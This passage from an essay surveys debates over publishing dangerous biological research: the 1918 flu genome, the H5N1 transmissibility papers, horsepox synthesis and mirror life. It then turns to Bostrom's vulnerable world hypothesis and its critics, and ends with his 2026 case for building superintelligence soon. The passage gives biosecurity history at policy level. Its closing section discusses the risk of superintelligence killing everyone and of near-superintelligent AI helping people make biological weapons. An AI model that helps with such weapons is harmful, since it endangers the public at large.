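*American Scientist* defended publishing the 1918 flu genome, arguing that a genome does not cause a pandemic by itself and that rebuilding the virus would take considerable expertise. Many people now have some immunity from related strains, hundreds of millions get a flu vaccine each year, and antibiotics can treat the secondary infections that caused many of the deaths in 1918. The war had also helped the virus spread, because the American troops who were crossing to Europe at a rate of 10,000 a month carried it with them.

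Kurzweil and Joy's first reason has become stronger, because custom-made DNA is far cheaper than it was in 2005. Their second was always doubtful for the 1918 flu virus, which killed about 3 per cent of humanity when there were no flu vaccines or antibiotics, and civilization survived. The genome was not a recipe for ruin, but they had grounds for calling it a weapon design, since a new release might still be a catastrophe.

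### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1, a bird flu, contagious among mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. H5N1 rarely infects people and doesn't spread reliably between them, but by 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. The death rate among all infected people is probably lower, because mild cases are less likely to be tested.

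The advisory board had been comfortable with the 1918 genome partly because it looked difficult to use. It thought the bird flu results would be easier to apply, so in December 2011 it urged the researchers to leave out critical details. Influenza researchers paused this kind of work while governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) held meetings. The Dutch government tried to control Fouchier's paper under its export laws. In March 2012 the board changed its mind and decided the benefits outweighed the risks. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June.

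Those who favoured publication thought that people monitoring wild birds needed to know which mutations to look for. *American Scientist* added that the results had already spread through conference talks, e-mail and gossip, and that flu viruses make so many copying errors that such mutations arise all the time. It also noted that the experiments used ferrets, not people, and that the new strains seemed no deadlier to ferrets than seasonal flu. Rees and Steven Pinker later wrote that the experiments had made the virus more virulent as well as more transmissible, which conflicts with the magazine's account.

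The argument from mutation has the same weakness as Frisch's argument from uranium ore in 1939. The individual mutations may be common in nature, but researchers can combine them in ways that nature has not. *American Scientist* suggested that these strains might not survive outside a laboratory. If so, they are less frightening, but knowing about them is also less useful to anyone monitoring wild birds.

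The US government stopped funding such experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. Imperiale and Casadevall note that the debate had meanwhile shifted from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse, to biosafety, which concerns accidents. Withholding a paper may hinder a terrorist, but it doesn't prevent a virus from escaping the laboratory that made it.

### Horsepox

In 2017 a team in Edmonton, Canada, revealed that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox that does not harm people. *PLOS ONE* published the details in January 2018. Few scientists doubted that somebody who could make horsepox could in principle make smallpox, so the eradication of smallpox no longer guaranteed that only two laboratories could have the virus.

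David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tried and failed to persuade a journal not to publish the details of the horsepox work. He told Michigan Public (2018) that people with a profit motive were pushing the work forward. The company that paid for it hoped to turn horsepox into a safer smallpox vaccine, and American government incentives could have made such a vaccine very profitable. Critics thought the scientific case for a new vaccine was weak, and they found the business case even less convincing.

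Nautilus presented the opposing argument that smallpox would remain a security threat and that monkeypox was becoming one, because people no longer get vaccinated against smallpox and so lack protection against both. Monkeypox did spread to more than a hundred countries in 2022, but health services responded with a vaccine they already had. The outbreak therefore supported the warning about pox viruses more than the case for horsepox.

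Coyne's *Horsepox* introduced four opinion articles on the dispute, including one by two of the scientists who made the virus and another by the editor who handled their paper. NTI's *Risky Business* complained that, 17 years after mousepox, no clear or routine process had weighed the risks before publication. The success of the synthesis had been public knowledge for months by the time the paper appeared, so withholding the paper could have protected only the details.

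### Information hazards

Bostrom had named this type of danger an "information hazard" in a 2011 paper, defining it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He distinguished many kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, and the news that a laboratory had made horsepox is a fair example. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public, which may best describe the fuss over mousepox.

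Lewis and colleagues tried to turn the concept into practical advice. They compared a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the most hazardous piece to publish is the one an attacker would find hardest to discover. That piece may be a practical technique rather than an experimental result. The right policy also depends on the attackers. A few highly capable attackers will probably discover an easy fact themselves, so hiding it mainly hinders people working on defences. But even an easy fact may be worth withholding if there are many unskilled attackers, because a lot of them would never have thought of it.

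Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, has applied similar reasoning to research that tries to identify viruses able to cause a pandemic. Scientists do this research to prepare vaccines and learn what to watch for. Esvelt thinks the knowledge is too dangerous, because not knowing which viruses would spread is one of the main obstacles for an attacker. In a September 2026 statement quoted in Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity*, he wrote that people could make a virus from a credible blueprint within "weeks to months". He conceded that any given design might fail, as most projects in biology do, but thought that enough attempts would still be a serious problem. He also argued that vaccines would fail against an enemy who could keep producing variants that evade them.

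Much of Esvelt's argument depends on the word "credible." An experiment on animals cannot show that a virus would spread among people, and an attacker who wanted to be sure would face the same uncertainty as the scientists. An attacker would also need tacit knowledge, which Aum Shinrikyo's biologists never acquired. But Esvelt is worried about people with much better training, and about a future in which there are more of them. His remedy is to leave such discoveries unmade, which also removes the need to guard them.

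Defenders of openness reply that secrecy slows defence. Their best example is a new type of botulinum toxin that researchers reported in 2013. They had found that existing antitoxins did not work on it, so they withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. This kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, their results contradicted the earlier finding about antitoxins, so secrecy had prolonged what seems to have been a false alarm.

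That example does not settle whether to disclose research on contagious agents, because a toxin does not spread from person to person, so disclosing too much about one would have limited consequences. Lewis and colleagues leaned towards at least some disclosure for the toxin but set a higher bar for mousepox, where they thought the worst outcome could threaten civilization. Covid-19 provides evidence for both sides. The quick design of vaccines depended on the early release of the virus's genome, which supports openness. On the other side, nobody had needed to identify that virus in advance, although years of research on its relatives had helped a great deal.

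Researchers' habits and career incentives both favour publication. A Mother Jones journalist observes in *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels about AI* (2026) that people who work on high-risk pathogens tend to assume it is better to publish, and doubts that they are right. Funders increasingly require scientists to release their data, and universities seldom promote them for choosing not to write a paper.

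A warning can be hazardous too. Al-Qaeda began a biological weapons programme because American officials had said how much they feared such weapons. Nielsen later faced the same problem when writing about recipes for ruin.

### The bet between Rees and Pinker

Martin Rees first made his prediction in 2002, staking $1,000 that an instance of "bioerror or bioterror" would have killed a million people by 2020, according to Hennessy's View's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet*. The version that Pinker accepted in 2017 was easier for Rees to win because it required a million casualties, which can include people who fall ill and recover. Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster. He was thinking less of organised terrorists than of loners with the attitude of people who write computer viruses.

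Pinker answered that such an event had never happened, that very few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a disease. He also thought people give pessimists too much credit because gloomy forecasts sound responsible. Rees replied that most of the total risk comes from rare, extreme events, so a long run of good years is weak evidence of safety.

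Rees and Pinker had not planned for a dispute over where Covid-19 came from, and in 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that the pandemic more likely than not began with a laboratory leak. *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024) explains that they took this rule from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own wording was too vague to settle the bet. Ridley, a science writer who thinks Rees was right, checked the list in December 2024 and found that none of the agencies had made such a statement. None is known to have made one before the deadline, so Pinker wins under the rule.

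Pinker did not think he had been proved right. He told Ridley he would put the probability of a laboratory leak at 60 per cent, and Rees also thought the odds had shifted that way. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, however, a 2026 poll found that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, still favoured a natural origin by about as much as two years earlier.

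### Mirror life

The earlier disputes all began after somebody had done the work. The argument about mirror life began years before anyone could create it.

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life uses almost only left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

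As WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains, immune systems recognise bacteria by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might escape them all, infect people, animals and plants, and spread through soil and water. Most existing antibiotics would not work on it. Scientists could probably develop new medicines for people, but they probably could not protect every other species. Nothing else biologists have argued about since 2001 comes as close to the tough artificial "bacteria" that Drexler imagined in 1986.

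In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report, warning that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of the scientists had regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found that the US National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million to two universities in 2019 to design and build mirror cells.

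Calls for restraint are more believable when they come from scientists with something to lose. Mirror life is also much easier to give up than the whole fields Joy had named. WHO sees few benefits in it beyond scientific curiosity. Individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

Some immunologists thought the warning was one-sided. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for a microbe to cause disease, and the many drugs that might help. British government advisers have also pointed out that reversed molecules might make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The bacterium would also find less food, since many nutrients would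 have the wrong handedness.

These objections suggest that disaster is less likely, but they don't rule it out, and nobody can test them directly without making the organism. The case for restraint does not require certainty, because the worst outcome is so bad and people would give up so little. It is harder to decide how much earlier research to stop. Some scientists want to draw the line at a mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds a cell's proteins, while others worry that early limits would restrict useful chemistry. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of an American workshop, includes the question of how anyone would detect a mirror organism.

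The warning was also an information hazard, since it described a possible catastrophe to anyone who might want to cause one. But the reasoning of Lewis and colleagues supports publishing it early, because no terrorist group could yet act on the idea, and the scientists, funders and governments who could prevent the catastrophe needed to know about it.

Official bodies have mostly responded with statements. In February 2025 nearly 100 experts signed an appeal against creating mirror life, according to ECOticias, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In a brief published by United Nations University, a UN scientific advisory board rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that Britain's main research funder merely added the subject to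 its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Sloan Foundation, a private American funder, has ruled out supporting the creation of mirror organisms, Hindustan Times' *'Mirror life'* reports.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, goes further by barring federal funding for research that is intended to produce, or risks producing, any of seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a biological agent more contagious or bringing back an extinct or eradicated one. The ban, as specified in a footnote, includes creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and says that it forbids experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's as well as the revival of the 1918 virus. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the definitions are too broad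 and would hinder work against infectious disease. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) share that concern.

The policy mainly controls funding. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky papers but does not require it, and it mostly does not restrict purely computational research. It would not have prevented two of the earlier disputes, since the mousepox work was Australian and a private company paid for the horsepox work in Canada. According to the policy, stopping all such research by American organisations would need further legislation. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and an earlier suspension of funding stays in force until they do.

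Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want work on laws and treaties to begin now because both take so long. They see medical and other defences as only a limited fallback. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimate that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, so even a treaty that took most of a decade to negotiate could come in time.

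## Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Scientists could describe the danger of mirror life long before anyone could create it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom was more concerned with inventions whose danger might not be clear in advance. He circulated the paper in 2018, and *Global Policy* published it in November 2019.

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others have been shades of grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mix of good and bad. A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

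MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, but this gives little reassurance about black balls that need no skill, since a few written instructions would preserve them. The claim about luck is harder to judge. The astronomer Milan Ćirković remarks in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that luck is notoriously difficult to prove in science. A long run of safe inventions is some evidence that black balls are rare, but a single black ball would confirm Bostrom's fear.

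### Easy nukes

When Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not know how hard it would be to build a bomb. Bostrom imagines a world where it turned out to be easy, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But colleagues would have had little reason to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If he and Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban physics outside guarded laboratories, the government could not have explained the ban in public, so dismissed students and lecturers would have tried to guess the reason. Some would have guessed right and shared the answer to impress their friends. Scientists in other countries would have made the discovery anyway.

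The government could have tried to control the materials instead. No modern country can do without metal, but police could have confiscated glass and batteries. They would probably have done so only after several cities had been destroyed. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the ban is enforced with paid informers, frequent raids on homes and execution on the spot for people who kept banned materials. In his pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb. Survivors would remember how to make one, so the danger would return once people had relearned how to make sheet glass.

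The thought experiment takes away the scarcity of fissile material and leaves secrecy, punishment and good intentions, which do not look like enough.

### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's formal hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...". This is his term for the present world order, which has three features.

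- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is limited. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, particularly when their vital security is at stake.
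- Motives are diverse. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. Bostrom notes that, as a share of the people alive, this is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. Civilization might survive such an event, and the threshold is well below the 90 per cent death toll that Nielsen sometimes uses. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent destruction on this scale.

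Under the hypothesis, humanity could still avoid doom by changing its institutions in time. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the ways a technology could devastate civilization by who would cause the damage and why.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens |
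|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | So many people can cause mass destruction that the few who want to are enough |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to use a devastating weapon |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people use a technology without realising that it will cause a disaster |

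In the example for Type 2a, nuclear submarines are easy to find and missile launches are hard to detect. The superpower that struck first would then suffer fairly little damage, so each might attack for fear that the other was about to. In the example for Type 2b, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, so ordinary driving and farming heat the world by 15 or 20°C. The strangelets of Type 0 are the lumps of strange matter that people feared the Brookhaven collider might create.

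A single case can fit two of Bostrom's types. Suppose that in 1942 physicists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the air, and had needed ten more years to settle the question. The ignition would have been an accident, but Bostrom thinks fear of a German bomb might have led the Americans to go ahead despite the risk. He sees the same danger in a race to build superintelligence, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a more reckless rival overtake it.

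Only Type 1 resembles a recipe for ruin. Whether a technology belongs there depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom compares a bomb and a germ that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to make. He thinks most cities would probably survive if the weapon were a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, but that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years if it were a germ that could kill billions from a single release.

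Type 1 is broader than Nielsen's later idea because it includes weapons, such as easy nukes, that would devastate civilization only if hundreds of people used them. The attackers would not need to coordinate, since in a large enough population several hundred people might each decide to destroy a city for their own reasons.

### Four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technological development, change people's motives, greatly strengthen policing, or greatly strengthen global governance.

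Bostrom thinks halting technology in general is unrealistic, and believes a permanent halt would itself be an existential catastrophe because humanity would never reach its potential. He does favour giving up some lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, where slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for an easier route to a bomb. He also defends differential technological development, the principle he proposed in 2002, but points out that if attack remains easier than defence, it only delays the danger.

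Changing people's motives looks even less effective against Type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. One user might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, a range of about four factors of ten. Halving the number of users helps only if all of them together could devastate civilization but half of them could not. For that to be true, the destructive power of each user would have to fall within a particular factor of two, which covers about 7.5 per cent of the range if each factor of ten is equally likely.

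The calculation applies to a technology that already has many potential users. If one person could use a technology to cause a catastrophe, but people willing to do so were so rare that decades might pass without one, halving their number would nearly halve the yearly risk. Screening the staff of a few advanced laboratories could therefore help when a dangerous technique is still difficult, as Bostrom agrees.

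More familiar safeguards also leave gaps. Censorship does not stop people from rediscovering a secret, controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere, and the threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom concludes that only much stronger policing and global governance could give civilization a general ability to survive black balls. Policing would stop individuals from using them, and global governance would stop states from attacking one another and deal with any state that refused to police its own people.

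### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very strong policing might involve. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates a guard could watch at any time. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to computers. When AI software notices something suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" looks at the pictures and can question the wearer or send the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people watch for abuse by the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how such a system could go wrong.

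Bostrom calculates that if the price of monitoring fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of global output. The $140 is an assumption, like Kahn's $10 billion for a Doomsday Machine. At that price, monitoring everyone in 2019 would have cost just over $1 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of global output at market exchange rates. The share is less than 1 per cent only after adjusting output for lower prices in poorer countries.

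The system's accuracy may be a harder problem than its cost. Bostrom thinks it plausible that nothing could deter more than one person in a million from causing mass destruction, or at least 8,000 people today. If the system stopped 99 per cent of them, at least 80 would still succeed. Civilization might survive the loss of 80 cities, but it might not survive even one release of a germ that killed billions.

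False alarms would also have to be very rare. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent people, or one in ten thousand of the world's population. A test that caught every plotter would have to clear 99.99 per cent of everybody else, and no known method of predicting violence comes close.

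Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear danger before building a worldwide monitoring system may mean waiting too long. A laboratory could publish a paper one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn its findings into a weapon the next, but the system would take years to build. He therefore raises the possibility of building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future tyrant would only have to turn on. To reduce the danger, several independent bodies might each have to give permission before anyone could use it.

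### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom argues that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that this reason gets stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. Critics often call him an advocate of worldwide surveillance, which is not quite right, because he does not judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against. He lists some of those, including despotism, pressure to conform and a world government that nobody could replace, but says almost nothing about how serious they are because he considers them well known.

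His practical advice is much milder than the panopticon. He suggests requiring background checks in some laboratories, tracking biological equipment better, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

Bostrom is partly to blame for the misreading, because a hurried official could easily take parts of the paper for recommendations. In a box of policy implications at the start, he writes that a general defence against black balls of the "easy nukes" kind would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In the conclusion, he advises readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general solution.

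### Is the danger growing?

Within days of the paper's appearance, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody had shown him a data series in which small groups were becoming more destructive, whether with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, computer attacks or financial crashes. He cited the writer Kevin Kelly, who had claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had compared historical weapons using an index of lethality. Sandberg found that the most powerful weapons had become far deadlier, but that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle. He found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do.

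This is good evidence against the claim that dangers from individuals have been rising steadily, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, whose hypothesis doesn't depend on such a trend. In his thought experiment, a chart of the damage done by individuals would have been flat until 1933 and then risen almost vertically. Kelly's claim also depends on what counts as working alone. The Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by himself, but he used an airliner that thousands of people had helped to build.

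Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law", a lawyers' saying that rules made for extreme cases work badly in ordinary ones. If extreme but unlikely disasters count in favour of strong government, then such disasters caused by strong government should count against it, and Hanson saw no easy way to weigh the two. He wanted Bostrom to look for overlooked dangers of governance as well as overlooked benefits. The complaint is fair, because the paper devotes many pages to inventive ways technology could go wrong and only a few paragraphs to how a world government could.

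*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* also objects that few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom would agree, but his argument requires only a few such people. The objection is more relevant to the size of the residual, because his figure of one in a million is a guess.

### Who decides what comes out of the urn

Unlike someone drawing a ball blindly from Bostrom's urn, researchers usually know roughly what they are trying to make, and somebody has decided to pay for it. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre criticised the field for neglecting such decisions. Their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, called for a thorough rethink of how people study existential risk. The 2024 version accuses leading writers of treating technological progress as nearly automatic, so that bans and moratoriums are hardly considered. Cremer and Kemp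 ask why adjusting the speed of many connected technologies should be easier than prohibiting a few.

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention banned the hostile use of such techniques. They think the ban curtailed further research. But the technique had not been very effective, and the treaty permits peaceful use, so many countries still seed clouds to make rain. States gave up little, so a ban on an effective weapon would be a better test of restraint.

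Bostrom anticipated part of this criticism. He writes that the urn metaphor needs changing for some purposes, perhaps by giving the balls different textures that hint at their colour, or by tying some together so that drawing one pulls out others. He replaces the single hand with a crowd of prospectors scuffling for "gold and glory, and citations". This is more realistic, but the prospectors still take whatever they can get, and nobody decides which part of the urn to search.

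Ćirković wants people to identify dangerous inventions before drawing them from the urn. He proposes making a real-world version of the "tech tree" often found in video games, a chart of which inventions make others possible, and marking the dangerous branches. He compares this to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who can tell which parts are likely to fail without understanding every part.

Mirror life is encouraging evidence for the proposal, since scientists recognised its danger perhaps decades in advance, but the mousepox result surprised the people who produced it. A detailed map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone who wanted to build one, so the mapmakers would face Szilard's dilemma about whom to tell. A rough map that only identified fields deserving caution might still be worth having. It would not replace surveillance against something as simple as easy nukes, because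 one clever student could discover what the mapmakers had left off.

### Whether faster progress would be safer

If some balls protect against others, drawing slowly may be dangerous too. In 2022 the economist Maxwell Tabarrok defended open inquiry, competition and individual choice, which he called Enlightenment values, against Bostrom's argument. He argued that faster progress gives humanity more chances to find an antidote before a black ball does its damage. For example, if people are likely to learn to settle other planets soon after they learn to wreck a planet's atmosphere, faster progress shortens the dangerous period between the two.

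Tabarrok was right that the outcome depends on the relative cost of attack and defence. In one of his examples, a virus that costs an attacker $5 per infection might require a vaccine that costs $1 a dose. But a newly discovered vaccine protects nobody until people have manufactured and distributed it. An attacker may need to succeed only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach most of the world. In the Covid-19 pandemic, many people died between the design of the first vaccines and their approval.

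The physicist David Deutsch had already made a more general case for speed in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. For example, people must have frozen to death on top of the materials for a fire because they didn't know how to light one. Since nobody can foresee every danger, Deutsch thought the best preparation was general knowledge and wealth, which help against asteroids and plagues as well as weapons. He also expected open societies to stay ahead of their enemies, because people who suppress criticism are slow to correct their mistakes.

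This is a strong argument against stopping research in general, a step Bostrom also rejects. It is weaker where the enemies of an open society can copy discoveries made by others, as Aum Shinrikyo did with sarin. An open society that invented a recipe for ruin and published it would lose its advantage at once. Deutsch's optimism therefore depends on defences also being possible and arriving in time. Bostrom would call a technology a black ball only if defences were impossible or came too late, so they disagree mainly about what is physically possible, and neither can prove his view.

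### Whether anyone could trust the protectors

Tabarrok also objected that a state with the power to prevent disasters might not use it that way. Economists have long known that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country pays them because a small, politically active group benefits. He thought that a government with total surveillance could remain rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even cause one to keep its position.

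Unlike farm subsidies, a pandemic that killed billions might also kill government ministers, which gives them a personal reason to cooperate. But fear for their own lives is not always enough, as Bostrom's account of the Cold War shows. Both superpowers recognised the danger of nuclear war and could have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, but after decades of effort they had achieved only limited reductions. Bostrom uses this history to argue that the world needs stronger institutions, but it is also a reason to doubt that governments would create good ones.

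Ćirković argues that surveillance, if it became oppressive, could create some of the people it was meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye is an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian governments and ideologies produce a significant share of the apocalyptic residual.

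A character in a novel is poor evidence, and several real examples do not fit. Asahara, Theodore Kaczynski and Eric Harris all grew up in democracies, if one counts post-war Japan, where Asahara was born in 1955. The effect could still exist, but its importance would depend on how well the surveillance worked. If surveillance doubled the number of people who attempted attacks but stopped 99 per cent of them, there would still be far fewer successful attacks than without it. If it stopped only 40 per cent, there would be more.

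Cremer and Kemp worry more about how governments respond to fear. In *Democratising Risk* they describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments take emergency powers in response to a threat and then keep them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions underpinned much of the later surveillance network. Nuclear weapons led to great secrecy and to the president alone having the authority to launch them. Cremer and Kemp also cite research on natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity.

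The Patriot Act also supports Bostrom's argument about timing. He suggests that a system designed carefully in a calm period might keep frightened politicians from hurriedly building a worse one. This would work only if the designers anticipated how their successors might abuse the system and the successors respected the safeguards.

Cremer and Kemp, citing Torres and the philosopher Peter Singer, make a broader charge that almost any action can look justified if it improves humanity's chance of a vast future in space. They do not accuse most people in the field of wanting this, but compare the danger to Stalin's use of Marx. The charge applies to some of Bostrom's other work, such as a 2013 paper in which he held that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk was worth more than saving a billion lives. It applies less well to the vulnerable world hypothesis, because Bostrom set his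 threshold for devastation at 15 per cent of people now alive and the argument does not depend on future generations.

In *Existential security* (2023), Tom Hobson of the Cambridge centre and Olaf Corry of the University of Leeds call Bostrom's paper the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical approach to security can lead. They ask who would act on humanity's behalf, and fear that a "global security elite" would protect the interests of powerful states and describe them as the interests of mankind. Bostrom's paper gives some grounds for this fear. He writes that one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would in theory meet the requirements of his argument, although he does not say that this would be fair or desirable.

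Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which has a direct and visible cause, from a risk, which is a condition that might lead to harm. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does. Measures against an invention that doesn't exist yet have no natural end, because the next ball might always be black. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures are meant to be proportionate to the danger. But nobody can measure the danger of an unknown invention, so a government would have wide freedom to decide what was proportionate.

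### The case for building superintelligence soon

In February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 445* on a new paper in which Bostrom argues for superintelligence despite the risk that it could kill everyone (Clark, 2026). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die, not to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their 2025 book that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

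His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence. With it, they keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everybody at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Many people would also refuse a bet that maximised their average lifespan, and Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between dying instantly and doubling their remaining years. His later models allow for this and for a preference for benefits that come sooner.

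Waiting may also make the launch safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is p at first and falls at a rate r each year, while people die at a yearly rate m before the launch and n after a successful one. The delay that gives the longest average life is then:

delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about eight months if the starting risk is 20 per cent and about nine years if it is 50 per cent. After those nine years, the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Waiting another year would no longer save more lives than it lost, because it would reduce the risk by roughly two percentage points while about 2.5 per cent of people died, most of whom would have survived a launch.

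Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then perhaps pausing for months or a few years before full use.

Bostrom had already raised the harm of delay in a note to the 2019 paper, where he described a "bleeding world" in which people keep dying of old age while humanity waits. But his emphasis has shifted from how strong global institutions might protect humanity from its inventions to the dangers of such control. In 2026 he warns that the machinery needed to enforce a pause in AI development could push the world towards totalitarianism. He finds a voluntary slowdown by a leading company, which would use up its lead, relatively attractive, though he admits that such leads last only a few months.

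In the new argument, AI systems just short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons, which would make a long pause more dangerous, while a superintelligence might help defend against those weapons. A pause might also last until people could run superintelligence on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern it, which would effectively be a Type 1 vulnerability.

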